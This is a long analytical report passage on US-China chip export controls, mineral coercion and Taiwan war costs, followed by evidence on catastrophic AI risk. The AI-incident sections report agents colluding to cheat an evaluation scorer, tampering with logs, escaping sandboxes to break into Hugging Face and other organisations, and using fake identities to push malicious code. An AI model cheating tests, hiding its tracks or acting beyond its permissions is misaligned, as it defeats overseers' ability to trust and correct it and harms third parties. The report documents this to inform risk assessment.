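Dividing a ten-year probability evenly between the years would also be a mistake, because the officials' account suggests that the risk is lower while the command is depleted and higher after 2028 if the election goes against Beijing's wishes. If the chance over ten years were 40 per cent, a constant yearly risk would be about 5 per cent, which would overstate the danger in 2027 and understate it later.

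### Whether chips protect Taiwan or endanger it

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips, so an attack would damage China's own economy. The United States and its allies need them too, which gives them a reason to defend the island. On this view, Beijing holds back because it expects both economic damage and foreign intervention.

The opposing view is that the chips make Taiwan a more attractive target. China's stronger motive would be to deny the chips to others, because it would gain little by capturing fabs whose machines depend on foreign engineers, software and spare parts. A blockade would cut the United States off from the best chips, and China would lose less from the shortage if American export controls already kept those chips out of China.

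Export controls have weakened the shield in this way. In 2019 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, made by Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, as the former US official Chris McGuire recalled in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. A war wouldn't deprive China of chips it already can't buy. But China would still have something to lose, because Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power from foreign data centres that run on Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes.

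McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded, so that Beijing could not hope to capture them. The threat would not deter an attacker who wants to deny the chips to everyone else. It is also hard to believe, because Taiwan would be wrecking its most important industry when it most needed friends abroad.

Both views may overstate the importance of chips. According to Centrum.cz, whether China uses force will depend on the condition of its army, the Taiwanese election and the likely American response. Of these, chips affect only the American response. If Beijing wants the island mainly because it considers Taiwan part of China, new chip factories in Arizona or Shanghai will change how damaging a war would be more than how much Beijing wants one.

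### What a war would cost

*Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (Bloomberg Economics, 2024) estimates that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of its annual output. It assumes that the US would join the fighting, Taiwan's advanced chips would disappear from the market, shipping in the region would be disrupted, the US and its allies would cut much of their trade with China, and financial markets would fall sharply. In the model, output falls by 40 per cent in Taiwan, nearly 17 per cent in China and nearly 7 per cent in the US. A blockade without a war lowers world output by about 5 per cent.

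These figures are nearly three years old. Companies have since invested heavily in data centres filled with Taiwanese chips, so the same shortage would probably do more damage now. New fabs elsewhere reduce the loss, but only for the chips they can make. The model also covers just the first year and leaves out nuclear war, so the damage from a war that went badly could be many times greater.

Even a small probability of such a loss matters. For a $10 trillion loss, each percentage point of probability adds $100 billion to the expected economic loss, not counting deaths.

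*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) is the best-known source on casualties. It describes 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. In most games, Taiwan survived as a self-governing island, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops within a few weeks. The games didn't include nuclear weapons, and they stopped long before a real war might.

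The same researchers added nuclear weapons in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), a series of 15 games run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese invasion was failing and the players on China's side feared a humiliating defeat. A successful conventional defence of Taiwan could therefore increase the danger of nuclear war. War games can show how a war might turn nuclear, but they can't be used to estimate how probable that is, because the players know that nobody will die.

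### How the two governments withhold chips and minerals

Economic coercion starts when the US Commerce Department requires Nvidia or its competitor AMD to get a licence to export a chip. If officials refuse or delay the licence, Chinese AI developers have to use weaker chips, rent computing power abroad or buy from smugglers. Their models take longer to train, and the American sellers lose revenue.

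Beijing can also restrict mineral exports. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. An American manufacturer that can't get a mineral first uses up its stock and then cuts production. A shortage of a cheap material can delay production of an expensive missile or chip. The damage is mostly lost output and delay, and much of it ends when trade resumes.

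Each side's restrictions have prompted more from the other:

- In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules to catch chips designed to fall just below the limits.
- In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.
- In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China restricted seven rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. It added more restrictions in October.
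- In late October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea, and China suspended many of its measures for a year.

A truce can leave much of a trade war's damage in place. This one, which Washington accepted partly because of the minerals, left some of these restrictions in force. Exporters still need general licences, and China still bans sales of these minerals to the US military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were far below their level before the trade war escalated.

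### The H200 and the new rules of November 2026

American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. In late 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful AI chip but no longer the company's best. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the makers had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

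Deliveries lagged behind approval, partly because Beijing had its own doubts. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences only in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to a Reuters report relayed by izvestia.kiev.ua in *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*.

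Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, but on 16 November the US restricted this. Data centres anywhere now need an American licence to provide large amounts of such computing power to companies based in China. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt.

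The rule could matter more than the H200 decision. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on enforcement. Finding out who is really renting chips is harder for inspectors than counting chips in a warehouse.

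China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks Beijing is keeping the AI chip dispute separate from the truce while leaving itself the option to escalate later. Xi has a domestic reason to wait, because he faces a major party congress in 2027.

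US policy on chip sales to China is uncertain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent advocate of those sales, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for Beijing, which China denies. Trump then persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate him, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Trump has also suggested that the US might sell Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Chinese planners can't count on continued sales or a permanent ban, so they have reason to build their own supply either way.

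By early December both governments had prepared further measures. Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, which could rise to 40 per cent if talks fail. It also warned companies that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize the assets of firms that obey foreign export controls, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). A multinational subject to both sets of rules can't comply with both. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), China will require export licences for certain robots and their components from 29 December, which extends its controls beyond raw materials to finished products.

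Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Several parts of the truce, including the pause on further rare-earth controls, expire on 10 January 2027. A return to last year's trade war is therefore quite possible in the short term, even if a war over Taiwan is not close.

### How far behind Chinese AI chips are

A lasting lead would begin with more computing power, which would let a country train better AI models, run more copies of them, and use them for research, cyber operations and weapons design. If the advantage kept growing, that country's government could eventually force decisions on its rival. Any of these steps might fail, because the rival could copy published methods, steal a model or train one more efficiently, and an army might use even excellent software badly.

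The evidence on chips is strongest for the beginning of this chain. In the ChinaTalk interview, apparently from autumn 2025, McGuire compared the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had slightly worse specifications than Nvidia's H100, which was already three years old. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful. Huawei planned nothing better than the 910C until the end of 2027. By then, Nvidia expected to have a chip 26 times as powerful as Huawei's new one.

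Huawei also makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 in 2025, while Nvidia expected to make about 5 million. McGuire calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia's total computing power, which is more than it plausibly could. He thinks Huawei is behind mainly because China can't buy the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips.

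McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which tightened the controls, so he has an interest in their success. His figures come from company plans and stated performance, including for 2027 chips that didn't exist yet. He also assumed for simplicity that each company makes only its best chip, which he admitted was probably wrong. But even if he overstated the gap tenfold, Nvidia would still produce far more computing power than Huawei.

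That gap between companies is larger than the gap in what the two countries can use, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese developers have obtained many of its chips. According to HK01, the Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that American chips would supply about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that share rented abroad. China's own chips would supply about a third. China's AI industry would be much weaker without foreign chips, but until the November rule it was not at risk of losing most of them.

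The evidence that the US is ahead now is stronger than the evidence that it could stay ahead long enough to dictate terms. The gap between AI models can narrow even while the gap in chips persists, and China could overcome the manufacturing problem in the 2030s.

### The AI dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started to discuss the dangers of AI while competing over chips. Officials held their first AI dialogue at a round of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, according to China's announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House described nearly the same agreement but called the subject "super intelligence".

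The channel could help prevent one kind of accidental escalation. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without anyone ordering it to. Beijing might take the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the channel. Without answers, officials who receive a warning may not know whether to trust it.

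US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI, but China didn't mention chips in its account of the meeting. The dialogue may make a crisis easier to handle, but it doesn't limit what either side builds or sells, and it doesn't address a blockade.

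### Do the controls make the world safer?

Supporters of export controls argue that a large American lead is the safest outcome available, because a country that is barely ahead would risk losing its place if it delayed a dangerous model for more testing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used this kind of reasoning in late 2026 when he asked Congress to ban exports of the most advanced chips to China, require makers to verify where chips are, and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Some supporters add that denying chips to Beijing would prevent AI-enabled tyranny.

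Huawei's history is good evidence that controls can slow a competitor. It had a leading chip in 2019, then made no AI chips until 2024, when it produced one substantially worse than Nvidia's. There is also some evidence that a lead makes cooperation easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI.

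Critics reply that the controls leave Chinese customers with no better choice than domestic chips, which gives China's chipmakers the buyers they most need. According to James, domestic chips had taken over much of the Chinese market by August 2026, and the H200 returned too late for Nvidia to win it back. A Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia's. If China eventually learns to make the whole supply chain itself, the United States will have lost both the sales and its leverage.

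The H200 episode complicates both sides of this argument. Beijing restricted imports of the chip to reduce its dependence on American technology, even after Washington had agreed to allow sales. That suggests China would pursue self-reliance with or without American export controls. But Beijing's fear of dependence comes partly from earlier American bans, and lifting them for a year or two wouldn't make that fear go away.

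Critics also say the controls harden the conflict. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. He thinks less competition between the United States and China would also reduce the pressure on American companies to behave recklessly. Chan thinks such a treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify than one on missiles, although large data centres are difficult to hide.

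The minerals ban of December 2024 is evidence that controls provoke retaliation, but Beijing's restraint in November 2026 shows that they don't always. The controls have clearly slowed China's production of AI chips. Whether the delay is worth the extra hostility depends on how soon AI becomes decisive for military power. If that happens within a few years, a temporary lead could matter enormously. If it takes twenty, China will probably have its own supply by then, and the main result of the controls may be that it no longer needs Taiwan's factories.

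### Likelihood and severity at the three horizons

"No estimate" in the table means that none of the sources named above gives a figure or a clear judgement.

| Harm | Horizon | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or blockade that stops Taiwan's chips | Short term, to late 2028 | Invasion "unlikely" before 2028; use of force more likely from 2028 if the governing party wins again; no estimate in numbers | War: about 10% of world output in the first year and tens of thousands of military casualties, more if nuclear. Blockade: about 5% of world output |
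| | Medium term, to late 2036 | 65% of experts polled expected an attempt to take Taiwan by force by about 2035; no estimate of the probability | Similar if Taiwan still makes most advanced chips; no estimate for a more spread-out industry |
| | Long term | No estimate | No estimate |
| Economic coercion | Short term | Already happening; parts of the truce expire on 10 and 27 January 2027 | Lost sales, shortages and delays; no estimate of total output lost |
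| | Medium term | No estimate | Probably lower if both sides find other suppliers; no estimate in numbers |
| | Long term | No estimate | No estimate |
| A lasting AI or military lead | Short term | The US leads in AI chips; no estimate that the lead becomes permanent | No estimate |
| | Medium term | No estimate | No estimate |
| | Long term | No estimate | Possible loss of self-government for the weaker side; no estimate in numbers |

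## How likely and how damaging harm from advanced AI would be

No AI system has caused a catastrophe yet, so the evidence on how likely one is comes from laboratory tests, incidents that did limited damage and experts' opinions. By contrast, analysts can base their estimates for Taiwan partly on past wars and blockades.

A catastrophe could come from misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do great harm, or from loss of control, in which no person intends the harm. A few people could also use AI to seize power, but that is mainly a problem of concentrated power.

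### AI help with biological weapons

Someone trying to start a deadly epidemic would have to obtain materials, make the pathogen in a laboratory and release it so that it spread faster than health authorities could respond. AI adds to the danger if it gets people past a step that would otherwise stop them. AI companies and governments consider this danger one of the most important new risks to study. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

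Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

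Four people in the LLM group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Chance could easily explain the difference. LLM users did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but that could also be chance. They also usually got further through the steps of each task. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single LLM.

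Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs reduce the chance of success, to 2.62. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely for every would-be attacker, the expected harm would rise by 40 per cent, although nearly all of them would still fail.

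The trial is good evidence that the LLMs of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but it doesn't settle how much risk current models pose. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the LLM group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models are also more than a year old. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong chemicals, and a better model might not make those errors. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to get without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

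### Simulated attacks on computer networks

To cause a disaster by hacking, an attacker would have to break into a network, take over more machines, reach a vital system such as the controls of a power grid, and do damage faster than engineers could repair it. AI can make each step easier and can attack many targets at once.

Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. Each task tests only one skill, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The simulated network has about 20 machines, and the AI agent starts without a password, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

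Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had completed "Cooling Tower", another simulated attack, on an industrial control system. That failure matters because causing physical damage often requires control of industrial equipment.

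These simulations are easier than attacks on a well-defended organisation because, as AISI notes, they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The results therefore show that the best models can take over a poorly defended company network by themselves, which is still serious because many real networks are poorly defended.

Developers can refuse dangerous requests to models that run on their own computers, but not to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. If open-weight models keep following this closely, safeguards on the best closed models will delay criminals by only a few months. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview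 and GPT-5.5.

So far, experts mostly expect more expensive crime. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the higher figure is less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of a war over Taiwan.

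### What has to go wrong for people to lose control

For loss of control to end in catastrophe, an AI system would have to pursue something its operators didn't want and carry out long tasks without help. It would also have to act where the operators weren't watching, keep running after they tried to shut it down, and control enough computers, money or machinery to do serious harm. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke rules, worked for days and acted unnoticed. There is no public evidence that one has survived a determined attempt to shut it down or gained lasting control of anything important.

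The most serious incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with a set of challenges called ExploitGym. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research.

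About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, according to Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym challenge. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. This work led to an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents joined the attack.

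The agents used exposed passwords and security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gain full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said customer data and services were not affected. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice the suspicious activity until 19 July. The company could still stop its agents, so the incident was not a loss of control in the strict sense. But the sandboxes had failed, and for about a week OpenAI couldn't have corrected the agents' behaviour because it didn't know about it.

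The investigators found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They also considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers, with much worse judgement. It is reassuring that they didn't find a plan to gain power, but the agents still broke into another company for an aim as trivial as passing a test. A more capable system might do far more damage for an equally trivial reason.

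### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed a simpler failure. Between April and July, an outside company's misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access, and they entered the systems of three real organisations. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a similar case from May, in which a Google Gemini model broke into three companies by guessing passwords and using exposed ones. Human mistakes let these models out, and better procedures would prevent such incidents. OpenAI's agents got past working barriers, so preventing a repeat requires barriers that improve as fast as the agents do.

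In a routine test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that the institute called some of the behaviour novel and potentially deceptive. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out related, forbidden attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on.

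Instructions can also encourage this behaviour. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for passwords and private records. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real server's address and went back to it, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The experiment is better evidence of how agents can behave under reckless instructions than of how they behave under normal ones.

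METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody can turn that number into a rate, because testers deliberately put agents in situations that invite hacking, which raises the count, and companies may have missed or not disclosed other cases.

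These incidents make it much harder to reject the loss-of-control argument's premise that capable agents sometimes break rules their developers meant them to follow, and in large numbers. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents inside AI companies could have started a small operation without permission, but that it would probably have failed once people investigated. METR found no sign that agents were seeking power over the long term.

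Experts disagree about how much time is left before such failures become dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks significant loss of control is already happening, because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*.

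People can also fear AI more than the evidence warrants. In November, failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator led to speculation about superintelligence. The companies and officials traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, and reported no evidence of a malicious AI system.

### How fast AI is improving

How soon harm from AI becomes catastrophic depends partly on how long AI agents can work without help. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and plots how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

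According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the time horizon was about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year.

The figures are much less precise than they look. For Opus 4.6, the statistical range is 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR skips some models, so the newest may be missing.

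A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 12 hours. The tasks are in software, where success is easier to check than in most work. The model also fails about half of the tasks of that length, and a worker who failed that often would be of little use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes. But this 80 per cent horizon has also risen quickly, and Mythos Preview's reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May.

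The most important recent evidence is METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI doing part of the research caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the work of improving AI, progress could keep accelerating. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders therefore can't check the analysis that matters most for whether the acceleration will last.

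### Why the forecasts are decades apart

METR's study persuaded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to bring its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.

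In April, the AI Futures Project was forecasting a milestone for programming alone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for this "automated coder" at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030.

One of the group's methods from August is simple enough to check. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that they worked twice as fast as they would without AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings:

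4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028, but the date depends heavily on the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. If programmers had instead been working only 1.04 times as fast, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, the date would be about 2030. The AI Futures Project was somewhat reassured that extrapolating from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates. But all three methods assume that a recent trend continues, so they could all be wrong together.

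The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much slower transition. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't would push the median to the late 2050s.

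Much of the gap comes from what each group is predicting. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before anyone could sell an AI that did better than good lawyers, teachers and accountants at that price. The institute also asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it is first built.

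AI Futures forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, while the panellists could allow for regulation, wars and shortages. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its study.

Experts disagree about what happens once AI does most AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect each generation of AI to build a better one quickly. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided on whether such an "intelligence explosion" is possible. Experiments still need chips, electricity and time, which could limit progress even when ideas are plentiful.

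The panel has recently been too cautious on one measure that can be checked. In spring 2026, its median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The panel expected eight hours by 2030, but if the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would rise from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in about six months.

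AI Futures has a different weakness, which is that its forecast dates move a lot, first later and then earlier. Lifland and colleagues say their November model may contain errors. Even thezvi, who shares most of their fears, wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 responses. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question had no deadline, and it combined extinction with a future in which people survive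 but no longer decide anything important.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated the risks they knew about, read each other's anonymous reasons and could then revise their answers. They estimated a 21 per cent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. For misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, the estimate was about 17 per cent. The experts lowered these estimates to 12 and 9 per cent if organisations adopted practical, cost-effective safeguards.

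These numbers are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. Either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion qualifies, and $100 billion is about 1 per cent of what Bloomberg Economics expects a war over Taiwan to cost. The experts could also count severe damage to democracy or privacy. The two probabilities can't simply be added, because the same event could fall under both headings.

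In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much more severe outcome, an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. A forecaster could consistently accept both these estimates and the much higher ones from Saeri and colleagues, since a disaster that costs $100 billion is far more likely than one that kills 800 million people.

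The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. If it happens, both groups put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035.

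Some researchers at AI companies give far higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Kokotajlo also gives about 70 per cent for a catastrophe such as extinction on the current course, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. These people know the technology well, but a researcher who thinks the risk is 1 per cent has less reason to announce it, so public statements overrepresent worried researchers.

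### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that the fear found in surveys is partly a product of how they are conducted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts give substantially different answers when the wording changes, and that people optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to take part. Only about 3 per cent of AI researchers named a threat to humanity's existence when University College London asked them an open question about their worries, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

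The open question is a useful check on what researchers think about unprompted, but it doesn't measure probability. Someone can consider extinction 5 per cent likely and still name job losses first. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the other.

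Another argument is that impressive test results don't carry over to the physical world. The biology trial supports this, as does the industrial simulation, which every model had failed at the time of the GPT-5.5 tests. Killing a tenth of humanity would require many difficult steps to succeed while people tried to prevent them. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything that large could happen. But this relies on a warning coming early enough and on governments acting on it.

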